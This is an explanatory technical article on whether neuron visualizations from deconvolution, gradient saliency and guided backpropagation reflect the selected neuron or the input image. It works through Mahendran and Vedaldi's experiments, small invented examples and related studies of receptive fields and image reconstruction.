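# Whether neuron visualizations from reversed networks reflect the selected neuron or the input image

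## How a network is run backward to picture one neuron

Deconvolution, gradient saliency and guided backpropagation are methods for picturing what a single unit in an image-recognition network responds to. Each method takes a trained network and an image, picks one unit, and carries a signal from that unit back through the layers to the pixels. This produces a new image in which, for example, a dog's eyes and nose may stand out while the rest of the photograph fades. All three methods date from 2013 and 2014, when networks had just become much better at recognizing objects and researchers had little idea how they did it. In 2016, Mahendran and Vedaldi reported in *Salient deconvolutional networks* that the picture barely changes when a different unit is picked, which casts doubt on whether it shows what the unit responds to. Whether their finding holds for each method depends on how that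 method carries the signal backward.

### From pixels to class scores

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. A convolutional network passes these numbers through a stack of layers to produce a list of scores, one for each kind of object in its training data. The basic unit is the neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the products. During training, backpropagation works from the last layer to the first to compute how the network's error on labelled photographs would change with each weight, and each weight is then adjusted slightly to reduce the error. This works because the whole network is a single differentiable function from raw pixels to class scores, as Stanford's course notes *CS231n Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition* describe it. Gradient saliency uses the same procedure to compute how a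 score would change with each pixel.

In a convolutional layer, many neurons share one small grid of weights, called a filter. The filter slides across the image, and at each position the layer computes a weighted sum of the patch underneath. With filter W and input x, the output at position (i, j) is the sum over u and v of W(u, v) · x(i+u, j+v). These outputs form a new grid, called the feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Deeper convolutional layers do the same to the feature maps below them.

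The weighted sum then passes through the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is active if its weighted sum is positive and off otherwise. Max pooling then shrinks each feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small window. The last few layers are usually fully connected, so every neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer below. The final layer produces the class scores, also called logits, which can be any number. A last step, the softmax, converts them into probabilities that add up to one. Below, "neuron" means both the units in the middle of the network and the class-specific neurons that hold the class scores.

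In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained a network on 1.3 million labelled ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. The network takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and applies 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels in its first layer. Four more convolutional layers and two fully connected layers of 4,096 units follow before the class scores.

First-layer filters are easy to inspect because their weights apply directly to pixels and can be displayed as small colour patches. A fifth-layer neuron's weights apply to the outputs of hundreds of other feature maps, so a person could not interpret them if they were displayed the same way. Researchers therefore want a way to trace a deep neuron back to the pixels.

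### What the inventors wanted from the pictures

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to show "what input pattern originally caused a given activation in the feature maps". They used a deconvolutional network, which already existed as a way of learning from unlabelled images, but they did no learning with it and used it only to probe a trained network. When they applied it to AlexNet, the network that had won the 2012 ImageNet competition, they found artifacts in the second-layer pictures and traced them to the large steps by which the first-layer filters moved across the image. They cut the step from 4 pixels to 2 and the filter width from 11 to 7. In the 2014 conference version of the paper, they reported that the revised network had a single-model error 1.7 percentage points lower than AlexNet's.

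Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a class instead of a middle-layer neuron. Given an image I₀ and a class c, they wanted to rank the pixels of I₀ by their influence on the class score S(I₀). If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, S(I) = wᵀI + b, the size of each weight would show that pixel's influence. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum, but near I₀ it can be approximated by one whose weights are the derivative of the score with respect to the pixels, w = ∂S/∂I, taken at I₀. To turn w into a map, they took the absolute value of each weight and kept the largest across the three colour channels at each pixel. A large value marks a pixel where a small change would move the score a lot, and they expected such pixels to lie on the object. They used the class score instead of the softmax probability, a choice they explained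 for a companion technique by noting that a probability can rise merely because the scores of competing classes fall.

Guided backpropagation grew out of the difficulty of applying deconvolution to a network without max pooling. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) had built such a network in *Striving for Simplicity*, but deconvolution normally relies on records that max pooling leaves behind. Without those records, it still produced recognizable patterns for the lowest three layers but no sharp structure higher up. They explained that a low-layer neuron responds to roughly one pattern, which can be reconstructed without a photograph, whereas a high-layer neuron responds to such varied patterns that no single image represents it. A reasonable reconstruction at that level therefore has to start from a particular image. They also acknowledged that the older method depends on an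 image, because it uses records from a forward pass, and so does not directly visualize what the network has learned. Mahendran and Vedaldi's later objection is, in a sense, an attempt to find out how far that dependence goes.

These methods are still in use. *Algorithm Descriptions*, the documentation for the PyTorch interpretability library Captum, covers all three, with variants for a single hidden neuron. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) applies guided backpropagation to heart recordings, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses Zeiler and Fergus's pictures to illustrate low-, middle- and high-level features.

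### The image comes before the backward pass

Zeiler and Fergus first passed the ImageNet validation images forward through the network and picked out the nine strongest activations for each feature map they displayed. They then projected each activation back to the pixels separately and printed the results next to the image patches that had caused them.

Mahendran and Vedaldi pointed out that this search already finds images representative of the neuron, before any deconvolution, because they excite it more strongly than nearly all others. If all nine patches contain dog faces, a reader can guess what the neuron responds to from the patches alone. The backward pass then only has to mark which parts of each patch were responsible.

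Zeiler and Fergus described a fifth-layer feature map whose nine image patches seemed to have little in common until the projections picked out the grass in the background of each. They also covered parts of an image with a grey square while recording a feature map's activity, which fell sharply when the square covered the region that appeared in the projection. This is decent evidence that the region matters to that feature map, but it doesn't show whether a different feature map would have produced a different projection from the same image.

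The other inventors' displays have the same limitation. Simonyan and colleagues printed maps for whichever class scored highest on each test image. Springenberg and colleagues used the ten patches that most activated each filter, and for the top layers they used the single largest activation in each image. A reader comparing the pictures of two neurons in these papers is nearly always comparing two photographs as well, and cannot tell whether the change of neuron or the change of photograph made the pictures differ.

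### Reversing the layers one at a time

The backward pass starts by setting every value in the selected neuron's layer to zero except the neuron's own. It then undoes the layers in reverse order. Simonyan and colleagues compared deconvolution with the gradient layer by layer and found that the two methods handle convolution and max pooling identically and differ only at the ReLU.

**Convolution.** A convolutional or fully connected layer computes y = Ax + b, where the matrix A holds the weights. The reversed layer multiplies by the transpose, x̂ = Aᵀŷ, where hats mark values in the reverse pass. In the forward pass, a neuron computes a weighted sum over a patch. In the reverse pass, its value is multiplied by each of those weights and placed at the corresponding position in the patch, and contributions from overlapping patches are added. Zeiler and Fergus implemented the transpose by flipping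 each filter vertically and horizontally. The transpose only roughly approximates an inverse, and in general it does not recover x from y. Applying it requires nothing from the forward pass, since A is the same for every image.

Reversing max pooling requires information from the image, because pooling a window of four values discards three of them. The forward pass therefore records which position held the maximum, and these records are called pooling switches. Suppose a window contains 1, 5, 2 and 3. The forward pass outputs 5 and records the second position. If a signal of 0.7 later arrives from the layer above, the reversed layer writes 0.7 into the second position and zero into the other three. Where windows overlap and share a maximum, the signals add. Zeiler and Fergus noted that the switch settings are specific to one image, so the reconstruction from a single activation looks like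 a small piece of that image.

**ReLU.** Let x be a ReLU's input on the forward pass, and let g be the signal that reaches the same ReLU from above on the backward pass. [x > 0] equals 1 if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Every method passes g down unchanged when x and g are both positive, and passes zero when both are negative. The methods differ when x and g have opposite signs.

| Method | Signal passed down | x = 3, g = −2 | x = −1, g = 2 |
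|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | g · [x > 0] | −2 | 0 |
| Deconvolution | g · [g > 0] | 0 | 2 |
| Guided backpropagation | g · [x > 0] · [g > 0] | 0 | 0 |

The ReLU mask records which units had positive x. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) calls the zeroing of negative g the backward ReLU. Gradient saliency applies only the mask, deconvolution applies only the backward ReLU, and guided backpropagation applies both.

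Only the mask follows from calculus. A unit that is off stays off when the pixels change very slightly, so the derivative along any path through it is zero. The backward ReLU has a less rigorous justification. Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that because feature maps are never negative on the forward pass, a valid reconstruction of them should not be negative either. In a footnote to the 2014 version, they added that they had also tried the forward mask and got significantly less clear pictures. Springenberg and colleagues wanted to exclude units that lower the selected neuron's activation, which are the units with negative signals. They acknowledged that with the backward ReLU, neither deconvolution nor guided backpropagation computes a true gradient.

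Two neurons may draw on many of the same lower units and differ mainly in which of those units count against the result. Because that last step deletes every negative signal, it also removes this difference.

Deconvolution suppresses negative gradients without applying the ordinary ReLU mask, but short descriptions sometimes misstate this rule. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such techniques, presents both deconvolution and guided backpropagation as suppressing negative gradients on top of the ordinary masking. Captum's *Deconvolution* entry correctly describes the signal as passing "without dependence on the sign of the ReLU input".

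*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes the gradient method from deconvolution by where the information comes from. At a ReLU, the gradient method uses information from the lower layers, which depend on the image, to decide what gets through, while deconvolution uses the signal from the higher layers. Deconvolution still takes its pooling switches from the image. Its pictures might depend more on the selected neuron than gradient maps do, but knowing where the information comes from is not enough to predict how much each source matters.

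Mahendran and Vedaldi use the name SaliNet for gradient saliency, DeConvNet for deconvolution, and DeSaliNet for the network that combines mask and backward ReLU, as guided backpropagation does. Older networks such as AlexNet contain a contrast-normalization layer, which deconvolution skips and the gradient does not. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that this makes little difference to the pictures.

### One picture, two arguments

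The same paper puts all of these methods into a single form. On the forward pass, each layer takes an input x and yields an output y together with a record r. On the backward pass, the reversed layer takes a signal ŷ together with that record and yields x̂. Chained from the selected neuron down to the pixels, the reversed layers make up one function:

x̂ = φ†(e, r)

Here φ is the network and the dagger marks its reversal. The selector e is a list of numbers with a 1 at the selected neuron and 0 everywhere else. Zeiler and Fergus used the neuron's actual activation instead of 1, but under all three ReLU rules this only makes the whole picture brighter or dimmer. The other argument, r, is everything the backward pass takes from the forward pass. Mahendran and Vedaldi call it bottleneck information because it keeps only part of what the layers computed. A mask records only whether a value was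 positive, and a switch records only where the maximum was. For gradient saliency and guided backpropagation, r contains the ReLU masks and the pooling switches, while for deconvolution it contains only the switches.

Both arguments specify the neuron, which makes the pictures hard to interpret. The selector, e, does so directly, while the bottleneck information does so indirectly because it comes from an image that someone picked for exciting the neuron. A picture might therefore look entirely appropriate to its neuron even if e had almost no effect on it.

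The choice of neuron also carries far less information than the masks and pooling records taken from the photograph. Choosing one class out of 1,000 takes about ten bits. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, the first layer alone has 96 feature maps of 110 by 110 units, so a mask for that layer would take more than a million bits, and there are about 290,000 pooling windows above it. The backward pass therefore has a lot of detail about the photograph available at every step, although the ten bits could in principle determine how all of it is used.

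If e mostly determines the picture, the picture characterizes the neuron. If r does, it mainly shows the input photograph, redrawn from records of the forward pass, and nearly any other neuron would have yielded something similar. Mahendran and Vedaldi tested this by holding r fixed and changing e, and the pictures hardly changed. Some similarity is legitimate, because the neurons for two breeds of dog may well depend on the same ears and muzzle, but it is a problem when the neurons have nothing in common.

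### A worked example

The following example shows how the ReLU rules differ, using a network small enough to work out by hand. The network is invented, and its weights were chosen to make the difference visible, so it is not evidence of how trained networks behave.

The image has two pixels, x = (2, 1). Four hidden units have the weights (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, 0), so their totals are 2, 1, 3 and −2. The fourth unit is off because its total is negative, and the ReLU mask is (1, 1, 1, 0). Two output neurons take input from the hidden units. Neuron A weights them by (1, −1, 1, 1) and neuron B by (−1, 1, 1, 1).

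When A is selected, the signal that arrives at the hidden units is A's list of weights, (1, −1, 1, 1). Gradient saliency applies the mask, which leaves (1, −1, 1, 0). Each hidden unit then spreads its signal over the pixels according to its weights, and the sum is (1, 0) − (0, 1) + (1, 1) = (2, 0). Guided backpropagation also removes the −1, which leaves (1, 0, 1, 0) and gives (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1). Deconvolution removes the −1 but ignores the mask, so it includes the fourth unit even though that unit was off, and the sum is (1, 0) + (1, 1) + (−1, 0) = (1, 1). The same steps for B give the rest of the table. The last column is the cosine of the angle between the two maps, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

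| Method | Map for A | Map for B | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.8 |
| Deconvolution | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | about 0.71 |

For images close to this one, the output of A is twice the first pixel and the output of B is twice the second. The two neurons therefore depend on different parts of the image, as the gradient maps correctly show. In A, the second pixel enters through the third hidden unit, but the −1 on the second hidden unit cancels it. Guided backpropagation removes the −1, so the second pixel reappears in A's map, which becomes (2, 1), the same as the input image.

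If we keep neuron A but change the image to (−2, 1), the hidden totals become −2, 1, −1 and 2, and the mask becomes (0, 1, 0, 1). (Negative pixel values are normal because networks of this kind usually subtract an average from every image first.) The guided backpropagation map for A changes from (2, 1) to (−1, 0), and the cosine between the two maps is about −0.89. When we changed the neuron instead, the cosine was 0.8. In this toy network, guided backpropagation therefore depends much more on the image than on the neuron. The gradient map for A also changes, from (2, 0) to (−1, −1), so it depends on both the neuron and the image.

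The deconvolution map stays at (1, 1). A network without max pooling has no switches, so r is empty and deconvolution gives the same picture of a given neuron for every image. Springenberg and colleagues could still picture the lowest layers of such a network by deconvolution, but they got no sharp structure from the higher ones.

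## What happens when a different neuron is selected

Neuron selectivity is the degree to which the picture φ†(e, r) changes when e selects another neuron and the image stays the same. To test it, Mahendran and Vedaldi recorded the bottleneck information r once from a single photograph, then ran the backward pass several times with different selectors.

### One photograph, three selectors

The experiment used AlexNet and a photograph of a house. For each of the three methods, the backward pass started at two depths: pool5, the last max-pooling layer, and fc8, the layer of 1,000 class scores. The experiment tested three selectors at each depth. The first picked the neuron with the highest activation on the house. The second picked another neuron at random from those whose pictures were not blank. The third was a list of random non-negative numbers, so that every neuron contributed in some arbitrary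 proportion. The resulting 18 pictures appear in one grid.

Mahendran and Vedaldi report that, for a given method and depth, the pictures from the three selectors barely differ, and that they are most similar at fc8. They report this for gradient saliency, deconvolution and guided backpropagation.

The random class neuron is the most informative case. A class drawn at random from 1,000 will nearly always have little to do with the network's top prediction for an image of a house, so a shared subject can't explain why the visualizations match.

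The random mixture adds something for gradient saliency. Once r is fixed, each reversed layer in that method is linear in the signal it receives, so the picture for a mixture of neurons is the same mixture of their separate pictures. Suppose each class neuron's picture is the sum of a part c that all neurons share and a part dₖ of its own. With weights aₖ, the mixture comes to

(Σ aₖ) c + Σ aₖ dₖ

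When the pictures for the class neurons are mixed, the parts they share add up, while the parts specific to each neuron mostly cancel if they point in unrelated directions. With 1,000 equal weights, the shared part grows 1,000-fold and the rest only about 32-fold, the square root of 1,000. The mixture therefore mostly shows what the class neurons have in common. If the picture for one neuron looks like the mixture, the shared part probably accounts for most of what a viewer notices.

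That shared part has little effect on which class the network predicts. The softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials over all classes, so adding the same amount to every score leaves every probability unchanged. A change to the pixels that raises all 1,000 scores about equally therefore barely changes the probability of "boathouse" relative to "goldfish".

Requiring that the second picture not be blank also affects what the comparison can show. A pool5 neuron outputs the largest value in a small window of ReLU outputs. If every unit in that window was off, the ReLU mask blocks the backward signal, and both gradient saliency and guided backpropagation give a blank picture. The small network worked through earlier has a hidden unit that is off, with weights (−1, 0) and a total of −2. Selecting it gives (0, 0) under both methods, but (−1, 0) under deconvolution,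 which ignores the mask.

Blank pictures are common. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, got them when they sent gradients back from the central unit of randomly weighted networks. A ReLU unit in these networks is off for about half of its inputs, and when it is off, no gradient from it reaches the pixels.

The class scores do not pass through a ReLU, so the condition excludes almost nothing at fc8. At pool5, for the two methods with masks, it means that the second neuron was also active on the house. Two neurons that respond to the same part of the same photograph might legitimately share some edges, so the pool5 comparison is weaker evidence than the one at fc8.

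### Why some pictures cover only part of the image

The fc8 pictures in the grid extend much further across the image than the pool5 pictures. Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute the limited extent of the pool5 pictures to the neuron's receptive field, the part of the image that can affect it. A reader who saw only a pool5 picture might instead assume that it covers a small region because the neuron responded selectively to that region.

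The size of that field follows from the layout of the network. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the width in pixels as

1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) · s₁ · s₂ · … · sₗ₋₁

where kₗ is the width of the filter or pooling window in layer l and sₗ is the step by which it moves. A first-layer neuron in AlexNet sees 11 pixels. The pooling layer above it combines three such neurons spaced 4 pixels apart, which makes 11 + 2 · 4 = 19. The next filter is five units wide, and its inputs are 8 pixels apart, so it sees 19 + 4 · 8 = 51. At pool5 the width reaches 195 pixels. A class neuron can draw on the whole image, because fully connected layers lie between it and pool5.

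For VGG-16, a deeper network from 2014, the same formula gives a width of 212 pixels at pool5, nearly the full width of a 224-pixel image. Yet its pool5 pictures also look like a patch surrounded by grey. Mahendran and Vedaldi took a guided backpropagation picture made from a photograph of a trilobite and rescaled its brightness to make faint values visible. The picture then filled a much larger area, because the backward pass had weakened the values at the sides but not removed them.

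They next ran the backward pass without any bottleneck information, passing the signal unchanged through every ReLU and placing it at the centre of every pooling window. Finally, they replaced the trained filter weights with random numbers. The response was still confined to a limited area, although neither the photograph nor anything the network had learned could have caused this.

Luo and colleagues explain the fading mathematically. Many paths through the layers connect the neuron to a pixel near the centre of its receptive field, but very few connect it to a pixel near the edge. In the simplest case, a one-dimensional stack of layers with filters of width 2 and every weight equal to 1, the gradient at each pixel is the number of paths connecting it to the neuron. With four layers, the gradients are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, and with more layers they approach a bell curve. With random weights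 of mean zero, the average gradient is zero everywhere, but its variance follows the same curve. The width of the bell grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical field grows in proportion to the number of layers, so the visible patch takes up a smaller share of the field in deeper networks.

Mahendran and Vedaldi wrote that the extent of the patch depends on the architecture "and not on the learned network weights or data". This is slightly too strong, because training can widen the patch, although a patch appears without any training. When Luo and colleagues trained a network to label street scenes, the effective width of the receptive field for units in its top convolutional layer grew from about 100 pixels to almost 150, out of a theoretical 505.

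In a convolutional layer, the selector e specifies a position as well as a feature map. Selecting a neuron further to the left shifts the receptive field and the picture to the left. This shift is a real effect of e, but it doesn't show what the neuron responds to. The house experiment used neurons at the centre of the image, so their pictures can be compared by the kind of pattern they contain.

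### The object stands out whichever class is selected

The result for class neurons seems to contradict the paper that introduced gradient saliency. Simonyan and colleagues found that the gradient of a class score highlights the object of that class well enough to locate it. It is not obvious how a map that barely depends on the class could do this.

Mahendran and Vedaldi, one of whom co-wrote the earlier paper, accept both findings. They printed maps of the most active neuron for a range of photographs, using AlexNet and VGG-16, and saw that gradient saliency and guided backpropagation do emphasize the main object, such as people's faces. They call this foreground selectivity. They argue that information about the object's location comes mainly from r. As the image passes forward, the network detects some foreground object, and the masks and switches record where the relevant units were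 active. Any signal sent back through them comes out on that object. On this account, choosing another class neuron does not move the emphasis to another object.

The earlier maps are equally consistent with highlighting the selected class and with highlighting whatever is in the foreground. Simonyan and colleagues displayed the top-scoring class, which is the main object when the network is right, so the same pixels would be highlighted in either case.

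Deconvolution lacks even this foreground selectivity. Its pictures from fc8 are nearly uniform across the image, and in a later segmentation test it did no better than a fixed blob in the centre. All three methods use the pooling switches, but only deconvolution omits the ReLU masks, so Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that foreground selectivity requires both. They also examine the contributions of the switches and masks separately, by comparing eight reversed architectures and experimenting with trained inverse networks.

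Testing the claim that selecting another class neuron cannot redirect the map requires an image with two recognizable objects and a map for each. Zeiler and Fergus had printed a suitable photograph, with several people and a dog. The strongest fifth-layer feature map responded to the faces, but the probability of the correct class fell when a grey square covered the dog. If the map for the dog's class highlighted the dog, and the map for something the people were wearing highlighted the people, that would count against the explanation in terms of r. Mahendran and Vedaldi's paper contains no such pair of maps. Their foreground maps all show the most active neuron, and their printed example of swapping neurons uses a house.

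It is also hard to say what the right map would be for a class that is absent from the photograph. The gradient for "goldfish" on a picture of a house marks the pixels where a small change would alter the goldfish score most. Those pixels may well lie on the house, because the network's units are active there. An unchanged map is therefore weaker evidence that the method ignores the selected neuron than it would be if both objects were present.

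### How much weight the comparison can bear

Mahendran and Vedaldi judged the similarity by eye. They gave no correlation, distance or other score for the 18 pictures, and did not say how many neurons they had tried. The paper refers to many more examples in a supplement, but its argument about neuron selectivity relies on the one grid. Mahendran's doctoral thesis, *Self-Supervised Learning Using Motion and Visualizing Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), repeats the experiment with the same house and adds no measurement.

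Judging by eye is more reliable for guided backpropagation than for gradient saliency. Guided backpropagation produces crisp outlines, so a viewer can see when two sets coincide. Gradient saliency produces a fuzzy patch of positive and negative values. For example, the four-pixel maps (3, −2, 0, 0) and (−2, 3, 0, 0) are both concentrated on the first two pixels, and at the scale of a photograph both would look like the same grainy patch. Yet their cosine is about −0.92, so they point in nearly opposite directions. A numerical distance detects this difference because it compares the maps pixel by pixel, while a viewer mostly compares where the patches are.

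Mahendran and Vedaldi also rescaled each picture by its own extreme values to make it clearer in print, which hid differences in overall strength. If one neuron's map were ten times stronger than another's but otherwise identical, the two would look the same.

The evidence is therefore good for guided backpropagation and deconvolution, but weaker for the plain gradient. Nie and colleagues later measured the gradient and found it clearly sensitive to the class. They cite the 2016 paper for the same observation, although it reports the opposite.

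The claim that the pictures depend mainly on r compares the effect of changing r with the effect of changing the neuron, but the experiment measured neither. Changing the photograph has an obvious effect in the printed examples, where the guided backpropagation picture of a trilobite looks like a trilobite. But swapping one photograph for a completely different one is a drastic change, and nobody had established how large a change to r would be fairly comparable to a change of neuron.

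AlexNet and VGG-16 are also old, and both end in large fully connected layers. For ResNet-50, a network from 2015, Araujo and colleagues calculate a receptive field of 483 pixels, more than twice the width of the usual input. The top convolutional neurons in ResNet-50 can in principle draw on the entire image, so the contrast in extent between pool5 and fc8 may look different there. The house experiment cannot show whether neuron selectivity is any better in such networks. Newer methods can have the same problem. According to *CASE* (2025), many methods that build maps from a network's activations still give nearly identical maps for different classes.

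### "Poor direct characterizations"

Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that reversed networks "provide poor direct characterizations of neurons, particularly of deep ones". They give a "partially negative" answer to the question of whether such networks are useful for visualizing neurons.

The word "direct" does not rule out indirect evidence. Because r comes from a photograph chosen because it excites the neuron, a picture made from r can still be informative, even if selecting a different neuron for the backward pass would have produced much the same picture.

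The swap covered only deep neurons, in pool5 and fc8, so it is not evidence about the second-layer pictures that led Zeiler and Fergus to redesign AlexNet's first layer. The conclusion also cannot apply where r is empty, as in the deconvolution pictures that Springenberg and colleagues made without max pooling.

Mahendran states the conclusion more cautiously in the thesis's closing chapter than in its introduction. The introduction calls the three methods unsuitable for visualizing individual neurons and gives this as the reason for not using them on a network that Mahendran set out to examine. The closing chapter limits the finding to deep layers and calls the methods' usefulness for single neurons "unclear".

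Mahendran and Vedaldi exempt a related technique called activation maximization, which creates an image for a neuron by changing the pixels step by step to increase the neuron's activation. They exempt it because the process starts from random noise, so no carefully chosen photograph has shaped r in advance, and because r then changes at every step as the image changes.

Simonyan and colleagues used activation maximization for class neurons, following the gradient of the class score with a penalty on large pixel values. They started from an image of all zeros, so at the first step r was identical for every class and only e differed. The resulting images were nevertheless representative of their different classes, and those differences can only have come from e, by way of the gradient. The plain gradient must therefore contain some information about the selected neuron, even where single maps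 for different neurons look the same to a viewer, and repeated steps can build up that information until it is visible.

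## What information the image passes backward

In the house experiment, Mahendran and Vedaldi changed the neuron while keeping the bottleneck information r fixed. They also varied how much of r the backward pass could use while keeping the neuron and the photograph fixed.

### Eight ways to reverse one network

The photograph shows a trilobite, and the selected neuron is the one in the last max-pooling layer that responds to it most strongly. The network is probably VGG-16. The paper's text calls it AlexNet, but the caption under the pictures and a later figure that repeats one of them both label it VGG-16.

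The backward pass can undo max pooling in two ways. It can follow the pooling switches, or it can always write the signal into the centre of the window, which requires no record. It can undo a ReLU in four ways, because the mask and the backward ReLU can each be present or absent. These choices give eight reversed networks, and the table lists what each takes from the photograph.

| At each ReLU | Signal placed by switches | Signal placed at the centre |
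|---|---|---|
| Mask and backward ReLU | masks and switches (guided backpropagation) | masks |
| Backward ReLU only | switches (deconvolution) | nothing |
| Mask only | masks and switches (gradient saliency) | masks |
| Neither | switches | nothing |

Judging by eye, Mahendran and Vedaldi ranked the backward ReLU as most important to the pictures, the masks second and the switches third. Without the backward ReLU, none of the networks recovered the trilobite's edges, and gradient saliency gave only a fuzzy patch. Adding the masks made the pictures considerably sharper. The switches helped only slightly. Guided backpropagation still showed a clear structure without them, and Mahendran and Vedaldi thought it arguably crisper than the deconvolution picture. The paper itself prints all eight pictures for only one photograph.

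The switches matter little only when the masks are available. Springenberg and colleagues trained a network without max pooling, then replaced its two-pixel steps with pooling windows so that they could record switches. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with or without the switches, while deconvolution failed completely without them. They propose that guided backpropagation can use the pattern of active ReLUs, which deconvolution ignores, in place of the switches.

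Gradient saliency and guided backpropagation use exactly the same information from the photograph, but gradient saliency produces a fuzzy picture while guided backpropagation produces one with clear edges. The amount of information in r therefore can't explain the edges.

### How the sign rule produces edges

Mahendran and Vedaldi explain the edges by polarity, meaning whether a signal is positive or negative. Let y be a ReLU's output on the forward pass, which is never negative, and let x̂ be the value that the reversed ReLU passes down. With the backward ReLU, x̂ is never negative either, so y · x̂ ≥ 0 at every unit. Guided backpropagation also ensures that x̂ = 0 wherever y = 0. Gradient saliency meets only the second condition, and Mahendran and Vedaldi consider the first necessary for reconstructing edges clearly.

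A made-up case with two pixels shows why. Suppose two units both have the weights (−1, 1), so they respond to a step from dark to light, and the photograph contains such a step. The units receive signals of 0.8 and −0.7 from the layers above. Gradient saliency adds 0.8 · (−1, 1) and −0.7 · (−1, 1), which gives (−0.1, 0.1), and the edge almost vanishes. If only the −0.7 arrived, the map would be (0.7, −0.7), a step from light to dark, the opposite of the photograph's. The backward ReLU deletes the −0.7, which carried information about the selected neuron, and leaves (−0.8, 0.8), a strong edge with the same orientation as the one in the photograph.

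### Rebuilding the photograph from masks and switches

A different experiment measures how much the masks and switches record about the image. It builds on a method from Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*. They trained a second network to predict a photograph from the outputs of one AlexNet layer. Training minimizes the squared difference between the predicted and real pixels. The best possible prediction is then the average of all natural images that could have produced those outputs, so whatever the layer has discarded appears as blur.

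Mahendran and Vedaldi gave such an inverse network the original network's output along with the masks, the switches or both. They then measured the L2 error, a distance based on squared pixel differences, on photographs that they had not used for training. Compared with masks alone, switches alone lowered the error by 36%, and both together lowered it by 46%. The error with both was 15% lower than with switches alone.

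By this measure the switches carry more information about the image than the masks do, although they made the least difference to the eight pictures. The number of bits doesn't explain this difference. Mahendran and Vedaldi do not name the network they inverted, but in AlexNet the masks take up about 660,000 bits, while the switches pick one of nine positions in about 120,000 windows, or at most 390,000 bits. Mahendran and Vedaldi also do not report the error for an inverse network with neither masks nor switches, so we can use the percentages to rank the two kinds of information but not to tell how much of the image r supplies in total.

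The two rankings are compatible because they measure different things. An inverse network is trained to use whatever it receives, so its error reflects what could be extracted from the switches. A reversed network gets no further training and uses the switches only to decide where to put a signal. A misplaced signal is off by at most a pixel or two within its window, though that offset corresponds to more pixels of the photograph in deeper layers. The backward ReLU doesn't appear in the inverse-network comparison because it is a rule for handling the signal and contains no information about the image.

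L2 error is also a poor guide to how sharp a picture looks. It counts every pixel equally, so a wrong shade across a large sky adds more error than a blurred outline. Dosovitskiy and Brox compared their reconstructions with those from Mahendran and Vedaldi's earlier method, which searches for an image whose layer outputs match the given ones. For the lower layers, the earlier method's images looked somewhat sharper but had much higher error, because colours and small details were slightly off.

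Switches alone can be enough to rebuild a photograph. In *Tunnel Effect in CNNs*, de La Roche Saint Andre, Rieger and colleagues joined a convolutional network to a mirror-image decoder and set the weights between the two halves to zero, so that only the switch positions reached the decoder. They trained the decoder on 40,000 ImageNet photographs, shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the typical error was 0.146 for the smallest network and 0.072 for the largest. The largest network's good result is not very surprising, because its switches took up 14 bits for each colour value, compared with 8 bits in the original image. The smallest network's switches took up only 1.75 bits for each colour value, and its reconstructions had dull colours but still showed the edges well.

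The first half of the network had random weights in these runs. When de La Roche Saint Andre and colleagues trained it to classify images beforehand, the reconstructions got slightly worse in nearly every case. A network can therefore hold a detailed record of the photograph without having learned to recognize anything. If a picture made with switches resembles the photograph, that alone isn't evidence that the network has learned the pattern in it.

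### Which units are active, and how strongly

Dosovitskiy and Brox ran a similar test on the masks. They took the outputs of a layer, set every non-zero value to the same positive number, and passed the result to their inverse network. For a layer that ends in a ReLU, this keeps the mask and throws away how strongly each unit responded. Reconstructions from fc6 and fc7, AlexNet's first two fully connected layers, hardly changed. They concluded that in fc6 "virtually all information about the image" is in the pattern of non-zero activations.

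This supports the view that a mask can record a lot about a photograph without containing any intensities. The finding applies to the higher layers of a network trained to classify images with dropout, which switches off random units during training. When Dosovitskiy and Brox instead trained the whole system to reproduce its input, the reconstructions became very sensitive to the same change. "All information" also refers only to the information the layer still has. The error from fc6 was about twice that from the last convolutional layer, and the reconstructions were blurry, with the right colours and roughly the right positions.

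The finding also does not conflict with the advantage of switches over masks. Dosovitskiy and Brox compared a layer's mask with the same layer's full outputs, and fc6 and fc7 have no pooling, so they have no switches. Mahendran and Vedaldi compared switches with masks across a network. Most of the photograph's fine detail is in the early convolutional layers, where discarding the strengths of the responses lost more information.

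### The comparison with Fourier phase

Masks and switches record where units responded but not how strongly. Mahendran and Vedaldi compare them to the phase of a Fourier transform, which also describes position without intensity. The transform writes an image as a sum of waves, each a regular pattern of light and dark stripes with its own spacing and direction. For each wave, the transform gives a complex number

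F = |F| · e^(iθ)

The amplitude |F| is the contrast of the stripes, and the phase θ determines their position. If the stripes repeat every 8 pixels, a quarter-turn change in phase moves them 2 pixels, and a half-turn change swaps light and dark. Phase therefore covers both position and sign. In a reversed network, the switches supply the positions and the backward ReLU supplies the sign.

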